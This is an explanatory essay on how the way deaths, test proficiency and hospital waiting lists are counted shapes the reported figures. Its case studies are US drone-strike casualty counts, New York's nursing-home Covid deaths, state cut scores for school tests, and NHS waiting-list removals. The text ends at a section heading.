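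The White House declined to comment on the record for ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, but an anonymous official confirmed a narrower rule. He said that if the government knew people in a house were building explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all the fighting-age men there were involved. This is easier to defend than a rule covering a "strike zone", which could be a stretch of road, because knowing that a house is a bomb workshop is some evidence about the men inside it.

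ProPublica could not establish when the practice began, or whether it applied to the military's strikes as well as the CIA's. Senator Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew of no change in how the government classified the dead. The practice may therefore not strictly have been a redefinition. If the CIA had counted the dead the same way since its first strike, its figures were consistent over time but understated civilian deaths throughout.

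The U.S. government denied the rule in a footnote to a May 2013 policy fact sheet, where it wrote that men of military age may be non-combatants and that officials do not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. But Becker and Shane had described the rule as a presumption that evidence could overturn, so the denial would be true if even one man had been cleared after his death.

### What a default does to the civilian share

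A strike in Yemen in August 2012 shows how this kind of presumption can affect the count. Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had just preached against al-Qaeda, went out after dark to meet three fighters who had come to his village, and took his cousin, a policeman, for protection. Missiles hit the five men as they stood arguing. Unnamed Yemeni officials claimed that all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters. Jaber's family spent years in American and German courts seeking to have him recognised as a civilian, and said that a Yemeni security official had offered them $100,000 and admitted a mistake, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). An analyst who knew only that five men of fighting age were standing together would have recorded five combatants, but the family's evidence makes the count three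 combatants and two civilians.

A hypothetical campaign kills 100 people in a year. Investigators establish that 30 were fighters and that 10 others, all men of military age, were civilians. Nobody identifies the remaining 60, of whom 50 are men of military age and 10 are women, children or old men.

| Treatment of the unidentified dead | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Men of military age count as combatants | 20 of 100 | 20% |
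| All count as civilians | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| None enters the count | 10 of 40 | 25% |

If the n dead consist of F identified fighters, C identified civilians and U unidentified people, the civilian share can be anything from C/n to (C + U)/n, depending on the default. The gap between these limits is U/n, the unidentified share of the dead. It is 60 points here, and would be zero if investigators identified everyone.

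A default for classifying the unidentified dead can also create a trend when the strikes themselves haven't changed. Suppose that the next year's strikes kill the same mix of people, but investigators reach fewer places and identify only 15 fighters and 5 civilian men. Under the military-age rule there are now 15 civilians, the 5 identified men and the 10 women, children and old men, so the civilian share falls from 20% to 15%. If everyone unidentified counts as a civilian, the share rises from 70% to 85%. An agency that uses the military-age rule therefore reports a lower civilian share when it learns less about the people it has killed, and the same agency usually decides how thoroughly to investigate.

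Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015) that the government had its default backwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross teaches that people should be presumed civilians in cases of doubt, because the law of war exists to protect civilians from attack. That presumption gives a pilot good reason to hold fire, but using it to count deaths afterwards would overstate civilian deaths, since some of the unidentified will have been fighters. Publishing the count under both defaults would show readers how much it depends on the choice.

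### The official release of 2016

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. It reports 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015. ODNI estimated that these strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

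ODNI repeated the 2013 denial and went further, stating that its range for non-combatant deaths included people whom there was an insufficient basis for judging to be combatants. This is the opposite of the default that Becker and Shane had reported. How far it keeps unidentified people from being counted as combatants depends on what analysts accept as a sufficient basis. ODNI mentioned giving or carrying out orders within an armed group and doing work for it similar to a soldier's, but did not state whether being next to such a person was enough.

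The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) pointed out that the denial contradicted years of press reports. In the same week, former military and intelligence officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that the practice had existed under Obama until recently. If they were right, analysts would have had to review the older strikes and reclassify the dead before the new default could apply to the whole period. ODNI wrote that review methods had evolved and that new information might lead to reassessments, which leaves open whether anyone did this.

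The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* also draws on leaked files, which cover Operation Haymaker, a military campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013. American forces declared some 200 people "enemy killed in action" during the campaign. The person who leaked the files said that analysts gave this label to dead men of military age unless they had evidence against it. This is one source's account of a war zone that the 2016 figures exclude, so it is weak evidence of how the CIA counted deaths in Pakistan.

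### The independent counts

Three groups kept their own counts, mostly from press reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also used leaked documents, court papers and its own fieldwork. According to its *Our methodology*, the Bureau records a minimum and a maximum for each strike. Where only one source reports civilian deaths, or sources conflict, it enters "0–X", with X as the highest number reported, so doubtful deaths raise only the maximum. If a report only suggests that civilians died, the Bureau notes this but does not change the count. It keeps no tally of militants because it found no accepted legal definition of the word. It had names for fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people it had recorded as killed since 2002.

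The Long War Journal, an American website that follows the fight against jihadist groups, counted only Pakistan and Yemen because it considered information from Somalia and Libya too uncertain. Its article *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) gives 100 civilians killed in Pakistan and 107 in Yemen. The third group was the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

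| Count for 2009–2015 | Civilians or non-combatants killed | Compiled from |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 64–116 | Intelligence, strike video, local officials, press reports |
| Long War Journal | 207 (Pakistan and Yemen only) | Mainly press reports |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380–801 | Press reports, fieldwork, leaked and court documents |

Some comparisons made at the time mixed different periods. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged the three groups' figures and got 474 civilian deaths, far above the official range. But his total includes strikes under President George W. Bush and in early 2016, neither of which ODNI counted.

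The independent groups' choices also affected their counts greatly. In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, a Columbia Law School study, Grut and Shah (2012) went back to the press reports that the three groups had cited for Pakistan in 2011. They found reports of between 72 and 155 civilians killed, 52 of them identified by name. From much the same material, the Bureau had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9. New America listed "unknown" dead separately, and counting them as civilians raises its minimum to about 30. The other differences arose because the groups read different numbers of reports, did not always update early figures, and sometimes left out data from sources they had listed. Grut and Shah did not claim that their recount was accurate, because reporters often depended on anonymous Pakistani officials and had no common definition of a militant.

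ODNI attributed the gap to its better information. Its analysts had video, informants and intercepted communications, so they might know that a man described in a newspaper as a villager had belonged to an armed group. ODNI also said that armed groups fed false claims to the local press. Both points are plausible, but video can miss civilian casualties. The Intercept cites a study of Afghanistan in which assessments from the air initially missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases that investigators on the ground later confirmed.

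The Bureau noted that its minimum for all the dead, 2,753, was strikingly close to the government's 2,436. This suggests that both had found mostly the same deaths and classified them differently. However, the Bureau's minimum is 317 higher than the government's for all deaths and 316 higher for civilians, so the two counts are almost identical once civilians are excluded, at 2,373 and 2,372. This match is probably a coincidence, because a sum of minimums from hundreds of strikes does not describe any actual group of people. But it means that the published totals cannot show whether the government had counted the missing civilians as combatants or had never counted them at all.

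Individual strikes are a better test. In December 2009 an American strike on a camp at al-Majala in Yemen killed 41 civilians, by the Bureau's account. That strike alone would make up nearly two-thirds of the official minimum for seven years. Associated Press reporters who reached Pakistan's tribal areas found that 56 of the 194 people killed in ten strikes were civilians. These 11 strikes killed 97 civilians, which leaves at most 19 for the other 462 strikes in the official count. The official range could still be right if civilian deaths became rare later, and the Bureau recorded only three in Pakistan between the end of 2012 and mid-2016. But the range would be too low if the other early strikes resembled the ones reporters visited. Outsiders could not check further because ODNI gave no figures by year, country or strike. The Long War Journal, which thought both the official estimate and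 the higher ones possible, also complained about this lack of detail.

### The reporting order and its revocation

Obama issued an executive order on the day of the release. Section 3 of the order required ODNI to publish such figures by 1 May every year, according to the Federal Register's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* (2019). ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), published in January 2017, reported 53 strikes for 2016.

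On 6 March 2019 President Trump revoked the third section of Obama's order and left the rest in place. In a letter to congressional leaders, the White House (2019) explained that Congress had since set its own reporting requirements. Congress had required an annual report on civilian casualties, which the government must publish unless the defence secretary certifies a threat to national security. But Trump's order describes that report as covering "United States military operations", while ODNI had counted strikes by the whole government. On the wording of the two requirements, the new count leaves out CIA strikes that the old one included.

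Since September 2025 the dispute has moved from the unidentified dead to the definition of a combatant. American forces have killed people on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration says were carrying drugs. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. Many specialists in the law of war respond that smuggling is a crime and that suspected smugglers are civilians. The civilian share of the dead is close to zero under the administration's definition and close to 100% under its critics', even if both sides agree about who was on every boat.

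### New York's nursing-home count

In April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, New York's nursing homes complained that they lacked protective equipment. Governor Andrew Cuomo replied that supplying it was not the state's responsibility, and asked the state Health Department and Attorney General Letitia James to investigate the homes. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health-law centre at Harvard, traces James's report of 28 January 2021 to this request. The report's best-known finding concerned the Health Department's own figures.

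New York's health department counted a death as a nursing-home death only if the resident died inside the home. If a resident caught the virus there but died in hospital, the department counted the death as a hospital death. Attorney General Letitia James's office compared data from 62 homes with the department's published figures and concluded that the department had undercounted residents' deaths by as much as 50%, according to Axios' *New York AG* (2021). The official count that her office checked was 6,645 deaths up to 16 November 2020, as Law360's *NY Health Officials Underreported COVID-19 Deaths, AG Finds* (2021) reports, and by January it was above 8,500.

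The rule did not explain every missing death. One home had reported 11 deaths on its premises up to early August but told James's office of 40, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New York AG finds COVID-19 nursing home deaths vastly underreported*. Of the 29 missing deaths, 13 had happened in hospital, so the rule excluded them. The other 16 had happened in the home, so the state should have counted them under its own definition.

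Within hours of James's report, the state's health commissioner, Howard Zucker, released the number the department had withheld. The Altamont Enterprise's *AG reports more nursing home residents died of COVID-19 than state data* (2021) gives his figures for confirmed deaths, and New York NOW's *NY May Have Undercounted Nursing Home Deaths By 50%, State AG Says* adds presumed deaths, in which nobody had confirmed the virus as the cause.

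| Nursing-home residents, March 2020 to 19 January 2021 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, died in the home | 5,957 |
| Presumed | 2,783 |
| Confirmed, died in hospital | 3,829 |
| Total | 12,569 |

The first two rows add up to 8,740, close to the old headline figure, and the third row gives the deaths that the rule had excluded. The Washington Times (2021) reported a slightly higher new total of more than 12,700.

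News reports of a 50% undercount were easy to misread. The 3,829 hospital deaths equal 44% of the old figure but only 30% of the new one. "As much as 50%" fits if it means that the true number was up to 50% higher than the published one, as in WABC's headline *Bombshell report says NY nursing home deaths may be 50% higher* (2021). A reader who thought it meant that half of the deaths were missing would have greatly overestimated the undercount.

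Zucker insisted that there had been no undercount. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *AG report* (2021) quotes him as saying that James wanted the state to count people as nursing-home deaths "even though they died in hospitals". His rule of counting by place of death was coherent, because the place is easy to establish and each death appears under only one institution. It shows how many deaths hospitals had to deal with. But families and legislators wanted to know how many residents the virus had killed, which required counting by residence. The department could have published both counts in one table.

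The number of residents who had died mattered politically because anyone judging Cuomo's own instructions to nursing homes would have looked at it first. Early in the pandemic, state guidance required the homes to admit patients with Covid-19. James found that this might have put residents at greater risk in some homes and might have obscured the data needed to assess that risk.

Cuomo's administration could still defend its record with the fuller figure. Zucker pointed out that the 9,786 confirmed deaths of residents were 28% of all confirmed Covid-19 deaths in New York, compared with 35% nationally, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research group. Under the old rule, which left out hospital deaths, New York's share would have been 17%. The comparison holds only if other states counted in a similar way, but Zucker could have made the same kind of argument months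 earlier with the hospital deaths included.

### The fight over the missing figure

ProPublica's *Cuomo Undercounted Nursing Home Deaths by as Much as 50%, Report Finds* notes that state and federal lawmakers had been demanding the figures on hospital deaths for almost a year. The Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, requested them in August 2020 under the state's freedom-of-information law and then sued. In early February 2021 Judge Kimberly O'Connor ruled in its favour, finding that the Health Department had not justified taking so long to answer. The department had said it wanted to finish auditing the data first. The audit was still going on when Zucker released his figures in January.

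Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, published an audit of the department in March 2022. He concluded that it had understated the deaths and presented the data to fit the governor's account.

A Health Department report of July 2020, which played down the role of the admission guidance in spreading the virus, also caused a dispute. The *New York Times* reported in March 2021 that Cuomo's aides had removed from the draft a higher death total that included hospital deaths. His administration replied that nobody had properly verified those deaths, and that the published report had made clear which deaths it covered. In 2024 a Republican-led subcommittee of the House of Representatives concluded that Cuomo had helped edit the report himself. Cuomo denied misleading the subcommittee about his role.

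The day after James's report, Cuomo replied that it made no difference whether people had died in a hospital or in a nursing home, because they had died. Some weeks later he conceded that the state had been too slow to provide information, but maintained that it had reported every death. This is a fair defence of the state's total, but it does not answer the complaint about the nursing-home figure, which people were using to judge a nursing-home policy.

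### Evidence of intent

No order or memo setting out the military-age-male rule has become public, so the evidence about its purpose comes from what officials told reporters, mostly anonymously. Those who defended the rule argued that men found with al-Qaeda were probably members of it, and they may well have believed this. If Brennan accepted the rule, he could also have believed his claim of no civilian deaths. But the government cited its low numbers for years while keeping the method secret, and then published totals that nobody could check. This is good evidence that officials wanted to avoid scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that anyone chose the rule to lower the count.

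New York's rule was easier to defend, but the evidence of intent there is stronger. The CIA may never have known how many civilians it had killed, since many of the dead remained unidentified and its default meant it didn't need to find out. New York's Health Department knew that thousands of residents had died in hospital, and it resisted lawmakers and a lawsuit for months rather than publish the number. The unfinished audit is a weak excuse, because the department released the figures before finishing it, as soon as James had published hers. The reported edits to the July draft would fit the same pattern, although verifying the data would have been a legitimate reason to withhold the total for a few weeks.

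## School tests: lowering the score that counts as proficient

American states judge their schools largely by the percentage of pupils who score "proficient" or better on annual reading and maths tests. That percentage depends on how well pupils do and on the cut score, the lowest score that counts as proficient. A state that lowers the cut score will report more proficient pupils even if every child gives the same answers as before.

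### How a state sets a cut score

Test results can't show where proficiency begins, so somebody has to decide. Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues write in their independent review, *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, that no procedure can find a "correct" or "true" cut score. Oklahoma law defines proficient pupils as those who have mastered the subject matter for their grade and are ready for the next one, and panels of teachers turn that definition into cut scores. The *2024 Oklahoma Standard Setting Report* by Cognia, the testing company that ran the process, describes how 66 teachers did this in June 2024.

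1. Cognia and the state's education department first described what pupils at each level can do. A third-grader (aged eight or nine) at the "basic" level can identify the main idea in part of a text. A proficient one can determine the main idea and supporting details of the whole text.
2. Cognia put the test questions in order of difficulty, placing each one at the point on the scale where a pupil has a 67% chance of answering it correctly.
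3. Each teacher, working alone, matched every question to the basic, proficient or advanced description.
4. Statisticians calculated the cut scores from these matches. In third-grade reading, the line between basic and proficient fell between the 11th and 12th questions.
5. The teachers discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise twice. Before the second round they also saw benchmarks, which were ranges for the cut scores based on the judgement of specialists from Cognia and the department.
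6. After the third round, they learned what share of pupils would pass.

A smaller panel then compared the grade levels. It objected to the fifth-grade reading result, where 59% would pass compared with 47% in fourth grade, although the teachers thought proficiency was harder to reach in fifth grade. Cognia adjusted that cut score. The final decision belonged to the Commission for Educational Quality and Accountability, a state board that Oklahoma Statutes' *Student performance level* (2023) empowers to set cut scores.

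The procedure is careful, but some of its technical choices affect the result. If Cognia had used a 50% chance of a correct answer instead of 67%, it would have placed every question lower on the scale, and the same teacher judgements would have produced lower cut scores.

### The 2014 target

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made the percentage of pupils who were proficient a national headline metric. It set a goal that all children would be proficient in reading and maths by 2014 but left the states to design the tests and choose the cut scores, as *The Proficiency Delusion* (Schneider, 2010) explains. Schools whose pass rates did not rise enough each year faced serious penalties, according to *Testing Patience* (The American Prospect, 2004). A school that started at 40% in 2002 would have had to gain five points a year for twelve years to reach the goal.

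A state with a demanding standard therefore exposed its schools to penalties that a lenient state's schools escaped. Schneider writes that states set cut scores so low that many pupils without basic skills passed. A state could do this without redefining proficiency, by choosing a low cut score at the start and keeping it, but parents who read that their child was proficient would learn very little. An article published by the American Federation of Teachers, a teachers' union, calls this the "proficiency illusion". Congress replaced the law in 2015 and dropped the 2014 goal, but states still set their own standards and report the results.

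### What moving the cut score does

If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the pass rate is 1 − Φ(c), where c is the cut score in standard deviations above the average and Φ(c) is the share of pupils who score below it. When 40% pass, c is 0.25. Lowering the cut score by 0.3 standard deviations brings c to −0.05 and raises the pass rate to 52%. That 12-point rise equals more than two years of progress for the school that needed five points a year.

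The same shift has a smaller effect at the extremes, because fewer pupils score there.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after lowering the cut score by 0.3 standard deviations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6 |
| 40% | 52% | 12 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |

Pass rates can mislead even when the cut score stays the same. Ho (2008), in *The problem with "proficiency"*, argued that the percentage of pupils who pass gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in scores and of gaps between groups. Suppose that group A scores one standard deviation above group B on average, and that every pupil in both groups then improves by half a standard deviation. The gap in average scores stays the same, but the gap in pass rates grows or shrinks depending on where the state set its cut score.

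| Cut score | Group A passing, before and after | Group B passing, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (at group A's first average) | 50% → 69% | 16% → 31% | 34 → 38 points |
| Low (at group B's first average) | 84% → 93% | 50% → 69% | 34 → 24 points |

A politician in the state with the low cut score could claim to have closed almost a third of the gap, while critics in the other state could complain that theirs was widening. Comparing average scores would avoid this problem, since both groups' averages rise by the same amount. Pass rates also encourage gaming. Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* cites growing evidence that schools concentrate on pupils just below the cut score, whose improvement can raise the pass rate, at the expense of others.

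### Placing state standards on a national scale

Changes in a state's cut score are easier to see by comparison with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test whose cut scores have stayed the same since the early 1990s. A sample of pupils in every state takes it, normally every two years. The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, uses NAEP as an independent benchmark to compare the states' standards.

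The method finds the NAEP score that is reached by the same percentage of pupils as meet the state's standard. If 70% of a school's fourth-graders meet the standard, and the top 70% on NAEP in that school score 241 or more, the state's cut score is equivalent to about 241 on the NAEP scale. Statisticians combine such estimates from all the state's schools in the NAEP sample. If pupils learn more, the state pass rate and the NAEP scores should both rise, so the NAEP equivalent stays roughly the same. The equivalent falls if the state only lowers its cut score, because the pass rate rises while NAEP scores don't.

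*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives the latest full results, which cover the 2021–22 school year. In fourth-grade reading, NAEP's own "NAEP Basic" level starts at 208 and "NAEP Proficient" at 238. The table shows where 48 states' standards for proficiency fell.

| Level matching the state's standard | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below NAEP Basic | 26 | 1 | 2 |
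| NAEP Basic | 20 | 43 | 40 |
| NAEP Proficient | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Most states had raised their standards considerably since the No Child Left Behind years, so the recent reductions began from a higher level. Standards still differed widely between states. The National Center for Education Statistics' technical notes to *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026) put Virginia's fourth-grade reading standard at 193 and Oklahoma's at 240, behind only those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

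The estimates are too rough to compare states a few points apart. Idaho and Vermont used the same reading test with the same standard in 2022, yet their estimated NAEP equivalents were 221 and 228. Sampling error explains some of this gap, as do differences between what NAEP tests and what each state teaches. Yee and Cramer also warn that NAEP Proficient does not mean working at grade level, and that their study doesn't show NAEP's standards are better than the states'. A state may set a lower standard because its test has a different purpose.

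NAEP mapping is also slow. The 2022 results came out in February 2026, and the National Center for Education Statistics has published only preliminary results for 2023–24. In those, only two states' standards for fourth-grade reading were at the NAEP Proficient level, and Oklahoma, Illinois, Alaska and the District of Columbia had all dropped to NAEP Basic. Part of the apparent fall may come from the simplified method used for the preliminary results, which have no margins of error. In 2022, Illinois's standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 237, one point below the Proficient cutoff, but the full study still placed it at Proficient because the margin of error reached 238. Illinois didn't lower its cut scores until the year after the 2023–24 tests, so its drop is probably an effect of the method.

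### New York, 2010

When New York State raised its cut scores in 2010, the share of pupils in grades three to eight who passed fell from 77% to 53% in English and from 86% to 61% in maths. In New York City, where Mayor Michael Bloomberg had campaigned for re-election the year before on rising test scores, the English pass rate fell from 69% to 42%.

State officials said the old cut scores no longer meant what parents thought. Pupils who passed in eighth grade too often arrived at college needing remedial classes, so the department tied the new scores to later results on the state's high-school exams. Researchers had also warned that the tests had become predictable. If teachers can guess the questions, pupils can reach the same cut score while knowing less of the subject, which in effect lowers the standard.

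The change made the state's results look worse, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to flatter the record. But the state's education commissioner and the head of its board of regents had both started in 2009, so most of the inflated results dated from their predecessors' time, and a low starting point would make later gains easier to show. Having these motives would not make the correction wrong.

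### Oklahoma, 2024

In 2017, Oklahoma raised its standard sharply to match NAEP, and pass rates fell by as much as 43 points. The education department held press briefings before it released the results. It also replaced its old scoring scale, which ran from 400 to 990, with one from 200 to 399, so nobody could mistake a new score for an old one. KGOU's *Oklahoma's education department quietly made changes that will cause big jumps* (2024) reports these details. The article is by the non-profit newsroom Oklahoma Voice, which uncovered the 2024 changes.

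In August 2024, Oklahoma districts and families received test results that showed a large improvement. The state education department, led by the elected superintendent Ryan Walters, had told districts in memos and newsletters that it was resetting its expectations. District leaders said it had not told them that this would change the pass rates. The scoring scale still ran from 200 to 399. Rick Cobb, a superintendent near Oklahoma City, guessed from the size of the jump that the department had lowered the score needed to pass. He said his pupils had probably made up some of the learning they lost in the pandemic, "but we didn't reverse 20% of it in one year". Julia Kirt, who led the Democrats in the state senate, noticed the change in her own child's scores, according to States Newsroom.

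Oklahoma Voice obtained the new cut scores through a public-records request. A source also gave it the department's internal analysis, which calculated the 2024 results under both the old and new cut scores. In reading, 51% of third-graders were proficient under the new cut score, compared with 28% under the old one. The 28% figure was about the same as the year before. If scores were roughly normally distributed, the third-grade reading cut score fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. In maths, the new cut scores raised the proficiency rate by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the grade.

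Walters called the reports "fan fiction" but acknowledged that the scoring was now "very different", the Tonkawa News reported. He said there had been no announcement because his staff were busy explaining the results to districts, but several district leaders denied this. He also denied that the state had released the scores, although they were on the department's website. Two Republican legislators complained that the department had "dropped the ball" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *McBride, Dick Lowe Discuss Student Test Scores*, 2024).

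It is less clear that anyone lowered the standard to improve the numbers. Walters said he had told his staff to stay neutral and leave the decision to teachers. But in Sequoyah County Times' *When setting test rigor, Oklahoma education officials wanted to avoid a 'thumb on the scale'* (2025), the testing expert Marianne Perie says the benchmarks shown to the teachers will have influenced them. The benchmark for third-grade reading implied a pass rate of 44%, well above the 28% under the old cut score. The teachers' choice put the rate even higher, at 51%, which weakens the theory that the department pushed them to a result it wanted.

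The decision to hold the exercise at all is more questionable. Cognia attributes it to new academic standards, which schools had adopted in 2021 and 2022. Davis-Becker and colleagues found that the state's technical advisers had told the department that these changes were minor and that a full reset might not be necessary. The department could have carried the old standard over to the new test. The evaluators could not find out why it didn't, partly because Walters and most of the staff they approached did not agree to interviews.

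When the commission approved the new cut scores in July 2024, the department had not given it the comparison with the old ones, although Cognia's report included it. *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore 'truth and transparency' to student testing* (Martinez-Keel, 2025) reports that Chad Buckendahl, one of the evaluators, told commissioners they had probably had less than half the information they needed. In March 2025 the Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Premature Cut Score Release Undermines Oklahoma's Education* (2025) accused the commission and Governor Kevin Stitt, who appoints its members, of political interference. Walters demanded higher standards from the commission, which had approved his department's proposal unchanged.

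The commission voted unanimously in May 2025 to restore the cut scores used from 2017 to 2023. Its staff at the Oklahoma Office of Educational Quality and Accountability wrote in *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) that the change was meant to match national benchmarks, ensure that proficient pupils were on track for college or work, and close the "honesty gap", the difference between a state's pass rate on its own tests and its rate on NAEP. The department objected that the commission had misunderstood the regulations, and it delayed the results.

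In October, KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) reported that the published rate for third-grade reading had fallen from 51% in 2024 to 27% in 2025. The department's analysis puts the 2024 rate at 28% under the old cut score, so the return to that cut score accounts for 23 points of the fall, and the rate under it fell by one point. Officials this time explained the drop and advised people to treat 2024 as an "outlier" and compare 2025 with 2023.

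There was a case for keeping the lower standard. Kyle Hilterbran, a superintendent in the small town of Watonga, thought the old standard was too high, and Davis-Becker and colleagues found that Oklahoma's 2024 pass rates were within the range of those in neighbouring states, often near the middle. They considered the teachers' procedure acceptable, and one of the options they listed for the commission was to keep its results and explain them publicly. The department's silence is much harder to defend. The department had calculated the pass rates under both rules, and one extra column in the published results would have shown families that their schools had not suddenly improved.

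### Wisconsin, New York and Illinois

FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* describes other states that have recently lowered their standards. Wisconsin reset its cut scores in 2024 and renamed its performance levels, changing "basic" to "approaching". The state superintendent, Jill Underly, argued that the new scores fitted what Wisconsin expects schools to teach, whereas the old ones followed NAEP. Critics replied that the state had made its results look better and removed the link to a national standard. Republican legislators passed a bill to restore the old cut scores, but Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, vetoed it in March 2025. Evers had also criticised how the department handled the change, but he said the decision belonged to the superintendent.

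New York, which had raised the score needed for proficiency in 2010, set new proficiency scores in 2023 for tests based on revised learning standards. The technical committee advising the state treated the poor results of 2022, after the pandemic, as a new baseline. Critics said this would hide how much learning pupils had lost. The maths pass rate rose from about 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, though the state warned that the two years were not comparable.

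In August 2025, Illinois lowered the scores pupils need to count as proficient in reading and maths. Tony Sanders, the state superintendent, argued that some pupils labelled as failing under the old scores went on to do well in college courses, and that the new scores matched other evidence of college readiness. Opponents replied that a state where many children read poorly should improve teaching before changing the definition of success.

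In 2022, Illinois's fourth-grade maths standard was equivalent to 257 on the NAEP scale, the highest of the 51 in the study, so Sanders had good grounds for calling it unusually severe. Wisconsin's eighth-grade standards were also high, at the NAEP Proficient level in both subjects. New York's fourth-grade maths standard was equivalent to 236, and only five places had a lower one, so it is hard to justify lowering it further on the grounds that it was too high.

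## England's hospital waiting list: removals that are not treatments

The National Health Service (NHS) in England keeps a list of people waiting for planned treatment led by a consultant, a senior hospital specialist. Voters and ministers judge the NHS largely by the length of this list. Unlike the school cut scores, the rule for counting the list has barely changed in recent years, and the dispute is about how entries leave it. More than three million a year leave without appearing in hospitals' monthly reports of completed cases. Ministers have cited the shorter list as proof that the NHS is recovering.

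### How patients join and leave the list

A referral to a consultant-led service starts a clock, which stops when treatment begins. It also stops if the patient declines treatment or dies, or if doctors decide against treatment, send the patient back to their GP (family doctor) or choose to monitor the condition for a while. Scans and other tests do not stop it. The NHS calls every clock stop a "completed pathway", where a pathway is the route that begins with one referral. Some people are on several pathways at once, so the list held 7.31 million pathways but only 6.17 million patients at the end of November 2025, according to The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*.

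Under the official standard, 92% of people on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks. Watson and Fisher (2025) note in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that the NHS has not met this standard since 2016. They wrote the analysis for QualityWatch, a joint project of the health think tanks the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation.

The pandemic made a growing list much longer, and it reached a record 7.77 million in September 2023. By then the Conservative government had promised to cut it, and a spokesperson quoted in *NHS waiting lists in England* (Humpherson, 2024) called this one of the government's top five priorities. Labour won the 2024 election on a pledge to restore the 18-week standard. Its deadline is March 2029, according to *Is the government on course to meet the NHS 18-week standard* (Full Fact, 2026). Labour also set an interim target of 65% for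 March 2026.

### Finding the removals by subtraction

The list at the end of a month should equal the list at the start, plus new referrals, minus the pathways that ended. Hospitals report the referrals and the completed pathways, but the sum never works out. The shortfall is the number of "unreported removals":

unreported removals = list at start + new referrals − completed pathways − list at end

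The figures for March 2026, when the government met its interim target, show the method. *NHS wait list down to 7.1 million as interim 18-week target met* (Simons, 2026) gives the size of the list and the number of new pathways.

| March 2026 | Pathways |
|---|---|
| On the list at the end of February | 7.22 million |
| New pathways | + 1.95 million |
| Completed pathways | − 1.72 million |
| Expected list at the end of March | 7.45 million |
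| Reported list at the end of March | 7.10 million |
| Unreported removals | 0.35 million |

The table's figure for completed pathways is inferred from the other rows and the total of just over 350,000 removals cited by Evans (2026), a Conservative health spokesman. Only about 324,000 of the completed pathways involved admission to hospital.

A figure obtained by subtraction is affected by errors in any of the figures used to calculate it. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) records that Sheffield's main hospital trust sent no data for March, so the national series relies on an estimate for it. Two calculations for November 2025 differ widely. The Independent reported about 346,300 removals that month, up from 264,000 in October. But the health department put unreported removals at 14.4% of all departures from the list, which implies only about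 260,000 if total departures that month were average. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by a specialist in waiting-list analysis, also found nothing unusual about November.

NHS England, which runs the service and publishes the statistics, explained what the residual contains in *Derived unreported removals* (2026). Much of it comes from late recording. If a hospital treats a patient in January but discovers in March that nobody recorded it, its March figures can include only pathways completed in March, so the patient leaves the list without ever being counted as completed. Patients who die or decide to go private can leave the list in the same way. Other removals are duplicates, referrals to a hospital that does not offer the treatment, and patients who missed their first appointment.

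Watson and Fisher also suspect a less benign cause. Some referrals wait for an appointment slot in an electronic booking system, which deletes them after 180 days without action. Hospitals should include these referrals in their returns but do not always do so. Nobody knows how many of these patients still need care, and some may never have been on the published list.

NHS England could find a recorded reason for about 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025. It compared them with ordinary completed pathways.

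| In 2025 | Unreported removals | Completed pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Missed first appointment | 11% | 1% |
| Some hospital activity before or after (minimum, from linked records) | 73% | 87% |

On this evidence, it is wrong to describe all unreported removals as untreated patients. But 113,000 is less than 4% of a year's removals, and hospitals that record the reason may not be typical. The right-hand column also weakens a claim by Karin Smyth, the minister responsible for hospital care. In Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026), a transcript of exchanges in Parliament, she says over 85% of removals are "a result of patient care". That is the share of completed pathways, and most of those patients saw someone at a hospital, but only about half started treatment.

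### Paying hospitals to check their lists

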